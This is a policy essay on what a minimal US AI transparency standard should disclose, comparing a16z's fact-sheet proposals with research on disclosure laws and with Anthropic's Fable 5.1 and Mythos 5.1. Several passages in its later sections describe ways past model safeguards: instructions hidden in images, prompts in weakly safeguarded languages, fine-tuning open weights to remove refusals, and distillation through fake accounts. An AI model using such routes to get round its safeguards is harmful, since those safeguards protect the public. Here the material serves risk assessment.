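# What a minimal national AI transparency standard should disclose for safety purposes

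## What a national AI transparency standard is, and what the shortest proposals contain

A national AI transparency standard is a rule from a country's central government that requires AI developers to disclose certain facts about their models. The United States has no such rule as of December 2026, though members of Congress, AI companies and investors have all drafted or outlined one. The shortest proposal would require developers to answer five questions that fit on a label, while the longest would also require safety plans, test results and accident reports.

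Each draft contains a disclosure mandate, a legal duty to release information that a company could otherwise keep private. A pure disclosure mandate does not restrict what the company does. For example, a food maker must print the sugar content on the packet but may use as much sugar as it likes. Drafters must decide who has to disclose, which facts to cover, whether those facts go to the public or only to a regulator, when the company must update them, and what the penalty is for an error. Much of the cost of complying depends on the penalty. Perault, in *AI Model Facts*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, points out that companies facing penalties (sometimes criminal ones) for an inaccurate or incomplete statement must spend heavily to avoid errors.

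In this debate, "transparency" refers to many kinds of disclosure, several of them unrelated to one another. Perault lists policymakers' proposals, which include impact assessments, results from red teams (people who attack a system to find its faults), the names of outside contributors, details of training datasets, energy use, and warnings that AI output may be wrong.

For safety purposes, the most useful distinction is between identity disclosures and risk disclosures. Identity disclosures are the basic facts that identify a model: its maker, release date, training-data dates, languages, input and output types, intended uses, and licence or terms. Risk disclosures cover what a person needs to judge how likely the model is to cause serious harm, such as capability tests, observed misbehaviour, security, and incidents. A minimal standard is the smallest set of required disclosures that still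 lets its intended readers make the decisions the law exists to support, so those readers must be named before anyone can tell whether a list is minimal.

### The basic terms

A base model is a general-purpose model that a developer trains from scratch and that others may adapt or build products on. A startup that trains someone else's base model further, for instance on legal documents, is fine-tuning it and is called a downstream developer. The distinction matters for disclosure because the startup usually doesn't know how the original training went.

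A frontier model is one of the most capable models in existence. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so drafters usually use the amount of computing that went into training as a stand-in. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, as did a Utah bill that died in the state senate earlier that year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Many base models fall below that threshold, so a law that covers base models applies to quite different companies from one that covers frontier models, even if both require the same information.

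Proposals for a transparency standard often refer to two kinds of document. A safety framework is a developer's published plan for identifying, measuring and reducing severe risks across its models. The AI company Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy. A transparency report, which developers call a system card or model card, describes one model's tests, limits and risks. A company can do one well and the other poorly, since the framework is a promise about the company's conduct and the report is an account of a single product.

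A bill that covers safety frameworks can easily go beyond disclosure. *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a Bloomberg Government article by the backers of one federal proposal, calls for large frontier developers to "publish and follow" their plans for catastrophic risk, which in US frontier AI laws means a risk of mass casualties or very large damage. Requiring developers to follow their plans regulates their conduct as well as what they disclose.

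Safeguards are measures meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help or acting outside its instructions. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, and monitor use. A model's ability without safeguards can differ greatly from its behaviour with them, so disclosing one is no substitute for disclosing the other.

The last term, preemption, is the displacement of state law by federal law. *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025) explains that under the US Constitution, once Congress acts, federal law prevails over any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can set a floor, which is a minimum that lets stricter state rules stand, or a ceiling, which stops states from asking for more. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have set a ceiling by barring states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency,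 audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, released a summary of a revised version that would let more protective state laws survive, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The choice between a floor and a ceiling matters most when the federal list of disclosures is short, because under a ceiling states cannot require anything beyond that list.

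### Three meanings of provenance

People who call for disclosure of an AI system's "provenance" can mean three different things, and bills on all three circulate at once.

People who call for AI transparency may mean disclosing who built a model. They may mean disclosing where its training data came from, as in proposals to make developers describe their datasets or list the copyrighted works in them. Perault suspects that the copyright proposals aim to influence pending lawsuits over whether training on such works is fair use. Or they may mean disclosing whether a machine made a given picture, video or text, as watermarks and content labels are meant to do.

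The answers are independent. A viewer can learn from a watermark that AI produced a video without learning which films the model was trained on. Someone who knows that a company in Paris trained a model still doesn't know which books it was trained on, and is no better able to recognize its output on a social network. A statute could require disclosure of any one of these without the other two. Below, "provenance" means who built the model, unless a sentence specifies data or content.

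### Andreessen Horowitz's two lists

The shortest proposal in circulation comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Its policy writing refers to "the founders we invest in", and *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (Johnston, 2026), a critic's survey of its holdings, lists AI startups among them, so the firm has money at stake in how much a disclosure law costs a startup. The firm says that because its funds run for 10 to 20 years, it needs products that people will still trust at the end of them. Both accounts of its interest can be true, and neither shows whether its proposed list of disclosures is a good one.

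The firm published "AI Model Facts" in April 2025 and was pitching it to policymakers around the country, Axios reported at the time. Perault offers the contents as examples of what a fact sheet could include:

- The knowledge cutoff, which is the date where the model's training data ends. A model with a cutoff in April 2025 will not know who won the basketball finals that June.
- The release date, so that people can tell whether they are using a developer's newest model and whether it came out before or after a rival's.
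- The languages the model supports.
- The location of the company's headquarters. Some users may prefer an American model to a Chinese one, or the reverse.
- Links to the terms of service and, where relevant, to content standards and privacy policies.
- Scores on objective, standardized benchmarks (common tests that allow comparison between models), but only where a benchmark is so well established that reporting it is neither controversial nor burdensome.

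Perault is much more tentative about benchmarks than about the other items, calling it "conceivable" that a law could require them. Axios noted that the firm did not specify who would set the standards.

Developers of base models would have to publish a sheet with each new model, in a consumer-friendly format, and correct it when they learned that something material had changed or was wrong. Downstream developers would not have to publish one, because they are badly placed to state facts about training they did not do. If lawmakers wanted something from them anyway, Perault would limit it to what they know first-hand, such as their own location or their own model's benchmark scores. Small companies that train base models would not be exempt, because he thinks a sheet this short would not burden a company of any size. He compares it to registering a domain name, which requires a name, contact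 details and a few dates.

Eight months later the firm folded a revised list into a broader plan, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* places the release on the Wednesday after the week in which President Trump signed an order pressing states to drop their own AI rules, which makes it 17 December 2025. Transparency is the fourth of nine "pillars". Under it, developers of base models would answer five questions:

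- Who built the model?
- When did it come out, and what period does its training data cover?
- What are its intended uses, and what types of input and output does it handle?
- Which languages does it support?
- What are its terms of service or its licence?

The December list exempts "less powerful models" but sets no threshold for which models count as less powerful. It also protects trade secrets and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and let anyone who has them run it.

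The firm kept most of the April list. It added the maker's name, the intended uses, the input and output types and the licence, and dropped the headquarters and the benchmark scores. Omitting the headquarters matters little, because anyone who knows the maker's name can usually look it up. Omitting the benchmark scores matters more, because they were the only measured result in either list, and a developer could fill in everything that remains without running a test. The firm gives no reason for the change, but it may have dropped the scores partly because it was unclear who would pick the benchmarks.

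The exemptions also changed between the April and December proposals. A small company that trains its own modest base model would have to publish a fact sheet under the April proposal, but probably not under the December one. Neither proposal covers a startup that fine-tunes someone else's powerful model. A large laboratory releasing its newest flagship model would have to publish about an index card's worth of information under either proposal.

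Everything else would stay voluntary. Perault notes that many developers already publish system cards and that Anthropic publishes its safety framework, and he expects companies to compete to offer the most helpful disclosures. He would not compel these disclosures. One reason is cost, since a large platform may have thousands of lawyers and a startup may have none. The other is the argument that forcing companies to speculate about future risks would breach the First Amendment.

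### What the lists are for

The firm says the purpose is to help people choose and use products. The roadmap compares the five answers to the nutrition label on food and says any disclosure must be useful to consumers, lawful, and not unduly burdensome for startups. "Transparency for transparency's sake adds costs without adding value," a16z writes. The items make sense for that purpose. Someone who wants help with last week's news needs the training dates, someone who writes in Tagalog needs the languages, and a business that plans to build on a model needs the licence.

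The same roadmap addresses severe risks separately from the five questions. Its third pillar suggests that Congress direct a technical federal office to identify, test and benchmark capabilities that bear on national security, such as the use of AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, and a model's ability to evade human control. The office would consult independent experts, and policy would be based on its measurements. Under the first pillar, prosecutors and regulators would apply existing criminal, civil rights and consumer law to people who do harm with AI. It would be unfair to fault the five questions for failing to reveal whether a model can help build a weapon, because the firm did not offer them for that purpose and proposed that the federal office do that testing.

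How reassuring the testing office is depends on details that a16z leaves open. a16z calls the office "one option" and does not say whether developers would have to give it access to their models, whether testing would come before or after release, or whether anyone outside government would see the results. A researcher, insurer or state official who relied on the roadmap's compulsory disclosures would have only the five answers. Under the roadmap, Congress would also take the lead in regulating model development and states would police harmful uses, so a state that wanted to ask developers for more might not be able to.

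### The position in December 2026

No federal statute requires even the five answers, and existing national commitments are voluntary. In September, six technology chief executives signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). States have gone further. Tam's law-firm overview, *United States*, lists California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026; New York's, which takes effect in January 2027; an Illinois requirement for yearly audits from 2028; and a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious contenders in Congress: the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft; the MONITOR Act; and the revised FRONTIER Act. All three go far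 beyond a fact sheet, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would override some state rules, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A new Congress will decide, with Democrats holding both chambers and a Republican still in the White House. AP found no clear consensus on which core ideas might reach a final bill, and no agreement on preemption. At a Washington panel on 1 December, a Utah Republican legislator was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive law within twelve months, and the head of a privacy group did not expect one either, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

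## Deciding who will use the disclosure and for what decision

A drafter first has to settle who will read the disclosure and what they will decide with it. Legislators usually skip this step. In *Full Disclosure*, a study of American disclosure laws, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) found that most statutes specify which organizations must disclose but describe the readers only in very general terms. The campaign finance law of 1971 named the electorate, and most laws refer only to "the public". Vague wording lets a law keep working when new groups of readers appear, but it also means nobody has to check whether readers can use the information.

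### The chain from publication to safer conduct

Fung, Graham and Weil study what they call targeted transparency: laws that make organizations publish standardized facts in order to reduce a particular risk or improve a service. For such a law to work, several things have to happen in order:

1. The discloser publishes accurate information that it would otherwise have kept back.
2. A user comes across the information while making a decision.
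3. The user understands it and chooses differently because of it.
4. The discloser notices the change and works out the reason for it.
5. The discloser changes its product or conduct in the direction lawmakers wanted.

People will use disclosed information only if it has value to them, fits their habits and makes sense to them. A hygiene grade has little value in a town with one restaurant, because diners have no choice to make. A fuel-economy sticker on a new car fits the way people shop, but few home buyers will read a technical report on local pollution. US employers have had to post data sheets on hazardous chemicals since 1983, yet one study found that workers understood only about 60 percent of the contents. Many workers also found it daunting to change jobs or to persuade managers to use different chemicals, so even full understanding might not have helped them much.

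A disclosure can change people's behaviour without achieving its purpose, and this is easy to overlook. Congress required nutrition labels partly to reduce heart disease. If shoppers read the labels on cookies and switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, the labels have changed what they buy without reducing heart disease.

A disclosure law can protect people who never read the disclosures. Since 1975 US banks have had to report their mortgage lending, and the data now include the census tract and the borrower's race, gender and income. Few borrowers look at the figures, but community groups, economists and regulators used them to find strong evidence of racial discrimination and pressed banks to lend more fairly. Banks responded most when they wanted to merge, because a separate law on community lending then applied to them. Fung, Graham and Weil assessed eight policies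 and rated this one and two others highly effective.

For AI, their account predicts that consumers could use simple product facts, such as the languages a model supports, but that a letter grade for model safety would probably fail. Simple ratings work when experts agree on the measure and users want similar things from it. When knowledge is changing quickly or is in dispute, a rating can confuse people, and only sophisticated readers can use the detailed data. A later article, *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013), argues that lawmakers should look for a tool other than disclosure where no agreed metrics exist, where officials can't communicate the risks clearly, or where the responsible agency lacks capacity. Tests for dangerous AI capabilities are so new that agreed metrics may not exist yet, which gives some support to people who would rather have binding safety standards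 than disclosure.

### The case that mandated disclosure usually fails

The best-known critics of disclosure laws are the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider. For *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, found several hundred disclosure mandates, and surveyed the research on whether such mandates work. They concluded that mandated disclosure chronically fails, and that where it seems to succeed, its costs generally exceed its benefits. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Ben-Shahar wrote more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

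Their explanation is also a chain of steps, but a much longer one. Lawmakers must choose a problem that disclosure can solve, decide how much to ask for, and write a clear standard. Disclosers must interpret that standard, assemble the data and deliver it, often against their own interests. The reader must then obtain the information, understand it and analyse it, perhaps while facing a first mortgage or a cancer diagnosis. Any one of these steps might go well, but the critics think it very unlikely that all of them will. They also argue that disclosure mandates drive out better regulation. In a later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) tell policymakers to work out which problems need a meaningful regulatory response and what response would help.

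Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is narrower than its slogans suggest. It concerns standard, pre-packaged information that a law makes a sophisticated party give to an inexpert one, and they say explicitly that they aren't claiming information never helps. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that they still overreach by ignoring many situations where mandates seem to work. A law-review reply, *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, argues that a disclosure's success should be judged by its aims. This is fair, because a mandate meant to change what companies do could succeed even if hardly any customers read the disclosure.

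The critics' arguments are strong against a consumer label offered as an AI safety measure, but much weaker against a technical report for professional risk assessors. Their warning about crowding out would apply to either if a legislature passed a disclosure law and then considered the problem solved.

### Restaurant grades, toxic releases and food labels

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. By mid-January the county was issuing letter-grade cards for restaurants to display in their windows. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, combined inspection records and sales-tax data for 13,544 restaurants with hospital admissions from across California. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5 percent. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score before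 the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned 5 percent more revenue than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent.

The hospital figure made the policy famous, and nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide went on to adopt restaurant grading. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the figure while designing a randomized trial for Seattle and found that it did not hold up. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, and Los Angeles admissions had been falling since a peak in 1994. When they applied the original method to other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading rules, they found nearly the same apparent effect. The original model also assumed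 that foodborne and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. With the rest of Southern California as the comparison, dropping that assumption changed the estimate from a fall in admissions of about 24 percent (−0.28 on a logarithmic scale) to almost no change (0.02).

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that the decline is clear when they compare Los Angeles with central and northern California. They concede that it is not statistically significant when they compare Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the Los Angeles rule may have had spillover effects nearby. Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument, because spillovers could explain part of the drop in 1998 but not a decline that began years before the grades existed.

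They did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so it still appears that diners saw the grades and spent their money differently, which gave restaurants a reason to respond. Whether fewer people fell ill is unproven. The dispute also weakens the finding on scores, because Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data to rule out that inspectors had simply become more lenient. Lenient or erratic inspection is a concern. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and concluded that inspectors in New York varied too much for the city's grades to be reliable.

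Where people see the information also appears to affect their choices. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting the city's hygiene scores on the review site cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent alert on the worst performers cut intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received one were less likely to get another.

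The Toxics Release Inventory is a closer parallel to AI risk, because the harm falls largely on people who aren't the company's customers. Since 1986, US factories have had to report each year how many pounds of each listed chemical they release into air, water and ground. The early rules exempted power plants, mines, and firms that used less than 10,000 pounds or produced less than 25,000 pounds of listed chemicals a year. Fung, Graham and Weil rate the inventory moderately effective. Environmental groups, regulators and plant managers used it, but ordinary residents seldom did, so for them the chain failed at the second step.

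The companies' own executives also used the disclosures. Many companies had never added up how much pollution they released, and some chief executives said that having to sign the reports made them confront the total for the first time. According to Weil and colleagues, some chemical companies cut pollution before the public or the press had reacted.

Measuring releases in pounds caused trouble, however, because a small release of one substance can be more dangerous than a large release of another. Journalists ranked factories by weight and named the "worst" polluters, which encouraged companies to reduce the weight of their releases instead of toxicity or human exposure. Some firms achieved "paper reductions" by changing how they estimated their releases. The law set a nominal penalty of $25,000 per violation, but the government had no systematic way to audit the numbers.

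Andreessen Horowitz compares its five questions to a nutrition label. Congress required nutrition labels on packaged food in 1990 to reduce heart disease, cancer and other chronic illness. Fung, Graham and Weil reviewed evaluations of the labels and rated them only moderately effective, even though the risks were to shoppers' own health. Shoppers had the facts in front of them when they chose, so the second step held. The third held only for some, because older and less educated shoppers had more trouble understanding the labels. Many shoppers also cared more about losing weight than about avoiding disease, and food companies struggled to tell whether the labels or something else had changed their sales. The law also exempted restaurants, where Americans spent about half of their food budgets.

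### Six groups of users and their decisions

The table below lists the groups most likely to use an AI disclosure, a safety decision each can make, and the information that would settle that decision.

| User | Safety decision | Information it turns on |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Whether to rely on a model for a personal task, or let a child use it | Intended uses, known failures in those uses, age limits |
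| Businesses building on a model | Whether to build on it, and which protections to add | Permitted uses, safeguards supplied with the model, whether they survive fine-tuning, known misbehaviour |
| Outside researchers | Whether to believe a developer's safety claim, and what to test next | Test methods and results, the version tested, how hard the testers tried to bring out dangerous abilities |
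| Insurers and investors | Whether to cover or fund a developer, and at what price | Past incidents, security of the model weights, the scale of possible losses, whether the developer keeps to its safety framework |
| Regulators | Whether to investigate, demand a correction or warn others | Capability results with and without safeguards, use inside the company, prompt incident reports |
| The developer's own staff | Whether to release, delay or restrict a model | The same test results, limits set in advance, the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk |

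Developers' staff belong on the list of users, even though they already work where the information is, because having to report can change decisions inside a company. The toxic release reports did so partly because someone had to collect the figures and sign them. A developer that must report a test likewise has to run it or admit that it didn't.

In the table, consumers have a modest decision about their own use. They can rarely do anything about severe risks to other people. If a label told someone choosing a chatbot for job applications that the model could help a trained chemist make a nerve agent, she would have no useful response, even if she understood the label perfectly. The information would not help her write a better application. Using the model would not make her more likely to be a victim, and the chemist would still have access to it if she cancelled her subscription.

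The US government's five-colour scale for terrorist threats failed for similar reasons. The threats were too varied for people to picture, and the advice that came with each colour gave them little to do. For example, the advice at the red level included staying tuned to television or radio.

Consumers could abandon a reckless developer in large numbers, or vote for politicians who promised to restrain it, but they would first need someone to establish that it was reckless. A researcher or journalist can't establish that from a label, so such public pressure depends on a detailed report that most of the public will never read. Public pressure would also sometimes be the wrong remedy. Weil and colleagues give the example of mercury in food, where a ban may be better than disclosure because people's varied responses would leave an unacceptable hazard in place.

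A consumer label and a risk assessor's report therefore need different contents. The label should be short and list facts a buyer can act on alone, such as languages and intended uses. The report needs methods, failures and uncertainties that would make a label unreadable. Giving both audiences a single summary number could lead them to repeat the mistake journalists made with pounds of chemicals, and developers could improve the number without becoming safer. Weil and colleagues describe this danger in hospitals, which may let unreported risks grow or turn away high-risk patients when the law requires them to disclose only some aspects of patient safety.

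### A working rule for "minimal"

Once the drafter has written down the users and their decisions, they can test whether the list of fields is minimal by striking out each field and asking whether the users could still make those decisions with what remains. If they could, the field should be left out.

The standard would omit energy use, which some AI transparency proposals include, because no decision in the table depends on it, though it may well belong in an environmental law. The standard would keep a statement of whether testers had the safeguards switched on, because otherwise a regulator couldn't tell whether a reassuring result means the model lacks a dangerous ability or merely refuses to use it. Where readers could use either of two fields to answer the same question, the standard can drop one.

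People will be tempted to invent a decision to justify keeping a favourite field. A drafter can guard against this by asking what the user would do differently depending on what the developer disclosed, and whether the user has the power to do it. If an insurer would charge the same premium whatever the developer wrote in a field, pricing insurance is no reason to keep that field.

The rule can also require adding fields to a list. If the law is supposed to support insurance pricing, among other decisions, and an insurer cannot set a premium even with every proposed field filled in, the list is too short to count as minimal.

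## What maker, release date, languages and licence tell a risk assessor

Andreessen Horowitz chose its identity disclosures with shoppers in mind, but each is also of some use to a risk assessor. They mostly help with practical tasks, such as finding out which company to contact about a fault or which languages to test. An assessor can't tell from these facts alone how dangerous a model is.

### Maker and headquarters

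Someone who finds a serious fault in a model needs to know whom to tell. A regulator needs a company it can question, an injured person needs one to sue, and an insurer needs to know whose losses it would be covering. A brand name may not be enough for any of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of the company's general-purpose models in the European Economic Area. A Spanish regulator would probably start with that entity, but a label that said only "Anthropic" wouldn't identify it. A drafter could easily fix this by asking for the legal entity responsible for the model in the country where the law applies.

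A developer's headquarters matters more to a risk assessor than to a shopper because it helps to show which government can order the developer to restrict a model. Notices on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* give an example from the summer of 2026. An earlier model, Mythos 5, became unavailable. Anthropic later announced the end of export controls on it and restored access for a set of US organizations, with the US government's approval. An overseas company considering building on such a model would want to know in advance that the US government could cut off its access.

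The maker's address is a weaker guide to which other laws apply. Anthropic's compliance framework covers both California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, so a company with one headquarters can answer to several governments. A company's good record is some evidence of how careful it is, but an assessor cannot safely rely on the name alone, because the same company can release two versions of a model on the same day with quite different protections, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos.

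### Release date and training dates

After an accident, investigators need to know which version of a model was running. A release date helps them rule versions out, but less reliably than it seems to, because staff and selected customers often use a model before the public can. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the announcement of the September pair, quotes early-access partners and refers to the company's internal pilot use. Both the early access and the pilot came before the release date of 1 September.

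The release date can also determine a developer's legal duties. In July 2026, Anthropic signed an EU code on AI-generated content that required it to watermark the output of models released after 2 August, so a regulator checking compliance first needs to know when a model was released.

However, safeguards can change after a model's release. Anthropic updated the biology safeguards on Fable 5, its June model, so that they fire 85 percent less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine than they did at launch. An investigator who knew only when Fable 5 came out couldn't tell which safeguards were running on the day of an accident. Restrictions can also differ between customers on the same day. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic blocked one known technique for copying a model's abilities, but at first only for developer accounts opened on or after 1 September.

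A model's training cutoff limits what it can have learned in training. If the data end in June, they won't include a software flaw published in July, so a company using the model to check code for security holes would need another source for recent flaws. A model that can search the web may still find the July flaw, which means an assessor of a finished product has to ask about its tools as well as the cutoff.

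Researchers can also use the training data cutoff to judge test scores. If a safety test's questions and answers were online before the cutoff, the model may have seen them in training, and its score could mean little. This may be the most valuable safety use of any date on the sheet, but it only helps researchers identify which results to doubt, because the test may not have ended up in the training data.

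Drafters would have to specify which cutoff date they mean, because developers can truthfully give two. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* distinguishes the end of the training data from the "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. For Fable 5.1, both dates are in June 2026. For Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the same page gives a reliable cutoff of February 2025, while Anthropic's help article *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. The roadmap's question about what period the training data cover would produce the July date, but the February date would be more useful to someone deciding how far to trust the model on recent events.

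### Languages, inputs and outputs

Joint tests by government AI safety institutes have found that safeguards work better in some languages than in others, so an assessor can use the list of supported languages to decide which ones to test. If a developer offers a model in Swahili but has tested its refusals only in English, the assessor knows to ask about refusals in Swahili.

A list of supported languages doesn't show whether a model's safeguards work equally well in each one, and the figures that developers publish alongside it can give false comfort. Anthropic's guide *Multilingual support* reports the company's model scores on a general knowledge test in 42 languages, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. These scores measure ability, so a model that scores almost as well in Swahili as in English can give nearly the same quality of help in both, including dangerous help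 if its safeguards are weaker in Swahili. A high score is therefore a reason to test the safeguards in that language sooner.

A list of supported languages will also tend to be too short for safety purposes. It covers the languages in which the product works well, which is reasonable for consumers, but a tester needs to know every language in which the model works at all. Anthropic writes that its models are capable in many languages outside the 42 and advises customers to test whichever ones they need. Someone trying to get round the safeguards can use any language the model understands, including those the developer doesn't support.

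Input and output types have a similar use. A model that accepts images gives an attacker another place to hide instructions, so testers should check images as well as text. A model that produces only text can't make a fake video by itself, but it can still have physical effects if other software acts on its output. Anthropic lists text as the only output of Fable 5.1, and in late August it previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment.

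### Licence and terms

The most important safety fact an identity disclosure can provide is probably whether the developer can still withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own or its partners' servers can suspend it, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and can add safeguards quickly. If the developer has posted the weights for download, it can't take back the copies people already have. Any flaw discovered later will remain in those copies, and a skilled user can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

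The roadmap would require disclosure of the licence or the terms of service, from which a careful reader can usually work out whether the weights are public. A drafter who cares about recall should require a yes-or-no answer on whether the public can download the weights, so that nobody has to read a contract to find out.

A hosted model is much easier to withdraw than a downloadable one, but others may still obtain its abilities. Thieves can steal the weights, and competitors can use distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers so that it picks up the same abilities. Anthropic writes that distillers often work on an industrial scale, through thousands of fake accounts, and that they can then release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards.

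The terms also set out which uses the developer forbids. This helps businesses comply with their contracts and gives the developer grounds to close an abuser's account. It does little to stop a determined criminal, such as someone planning a chemical attack, who is unlikely to care about breaching a licence. If the model's weights are open, the developer may not know who is using it.

Public terms may not cover every user either. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the contract and safeguards adequate. An assessor who collected only the published policy could miss the rules for some of the most powerful users.

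### Intended uses

A statement of intended uses gives people a baseline for judging misuse. If a developer describes a model as a tutor for schoolchildren and a clinic uses it to set drug doses, an investigator can see that the clinic went outside the stated purpose. The developer's tests may not have covered dosing.

A more specific baseline is more useful, but developers of general-purpose models have little reason to be specific. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as a model "for demanding reasoning and long-horizon agentic work", meaning long tasks it carries out largely by itself. That description could cover both drafting a merger agreement and breaking into a bank's computer systems. A developer might also write a narrow statement to shift blame, declaring every risky use unintended while knowing that customers will try it.

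For some activities, a developer's fact sheet can't settle what counts as misuse, because that depends on who is asking and what permission they have. Penetration testing, for example, means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Running the same commands without permission is a crime. Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5.1 divert such requests to other models, while the company runs a program to give vetted security teams more freedom.

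### Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

The September pair share identical weights, and Anthropic describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards. This makes them an unusually clean test of the identity disclosures, because a fact sheet adequate for judging risk ought to let a reader tell them apart.

The table's entries come from Anthropic's system card, announcement, Usage Policy and product pages for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. *Claude Mythos 5.1* is the product page for the restricted version. The table includes the two items that appeared only in the April list.

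| Identity disclosure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Different? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Anthropic; in the European Economic Area, Anthropic Ireland, Limited | Anthropic; in the European Economic Area, Anthropic Ireland, Limited | No |
| Headquarters (April list only) | Absent from the product page and the system card's introduction | Absent from the product page and the system card's introduction | No |
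| Release date | 1 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 | No |
| End of training data | June 2026 | June 2026 | No |
| Inputs and outputs | Text and images in, text out | Text and images in, text out | No |
| Languages | "Multilingual", with quality varying by language | "Multilingual", with quality varying by language | No |
| Intended uses | Demanding reasoning and long tasks that the model carries out itself | The same model for verified organizations, with safeguards suited to cybersecurity and the life sciences | Yes |
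| Terms | Usage Policy, with general availability | Usage Policy, plus admission to a verification program | Yes |
| Benchmark score (April list only), on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 55.8% | 60.9% | Yes |

Under the December list, the entries for the two models would differ only in intended uses and terms. A reader would learn that Anthropic vets the organizations that use Mythos and that they work in sensitive fields. The reader might guess that the company has relaxed something, or might equally guess, wrongly, that Mythos is a specialist model with extra training in biology. The Mythos entry for intended uses mentions safeguards only because Anthropic chose to mention them. The company could have fully answered the question with "cybersecurity and life sciences research".

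AWS (2026), the cloud company that resells both models, describes Mythos 5.1 as the same underlying model "with its full cyber and bio capabilities retained". A customer could easily conclude, wrongly, that Anthropic had removed those abilities from Fable. The two models have identical weights, so Fable has them too, and only its safeguards keep users from reaching them. Anyone who defeated those safeguards would have something close to Mythos. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, a severe way round the safeguards, for Fable 5.1. An assessor relying on the fact sheet wouldn't know to ask about one.

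Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 differ in their safeguards, which the developer can easily describe once it has a reason to. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but its safeguards send requests for exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) or penetration tests to one of Anthropic's Opus models. They do the same with research and development questions in the life sciences. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these limits for vetted users, but the limits vary by access program, so an assessor can't tell from the name "Mythos 5.1" which safeguards apply. Biologists in the life sciences program get looser biology safeguards and keep all the others, while Anthropic planned to relax the cybersecurity safeguards through a separate program for security teams.

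Benchmark scores would have given the reader a better clue. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so the gap of about five percentage points between them on Terminal-Bench 4.0 probably comes mostly from the safeguards. Anthropic tested Fable with the safeguards on and says a likely reason for its lower scores is that weaker models answered the requests the safeguards diverted. But a reader who saw only the two scores would probably conclude that Mythos was slightly better at coding, so the reader also needs a sentence about the safeguards to interpret them.

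Anthropic's voluntary documents contain that sentence, but in conflicting versions. Anthropic writes in the system card's summary that Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards", but later in the card that it "has no safeguards" and reflects the model's underlying capabilities. The later phrase may refer to the version Anthropic used for testing, since vetted users still face some limits, according to the announcement. A regulator would want to know which statement applies to the product customers use.

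Depending on how the law defines a model, the sheets might not distinguish Fable from Mythos. Perault would require a sheet each time a developer releases a new base model. Anthropic calls Fable and Mythos "two configurations" of one model and published one system card for both, so under that rule it could reasonably publish a single sheet. To distinguish them, the law would have to require a sheet for each configuration a developer offers, or a list of the configurations on one sheet.

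### Products that don't name their base model

These facts are useless to someone who doesn't know which model a product contains. Suppose a company takes a downloadable model, trains it further on customer-service calls and sells the result under its own brand. Even if the original developer has published an accurate fact sheet, the company's customers can't use it to check the base model's licence or training dates. If a researcher then finds that the base model leaks private data, customers can't tell that the warning concerns them.

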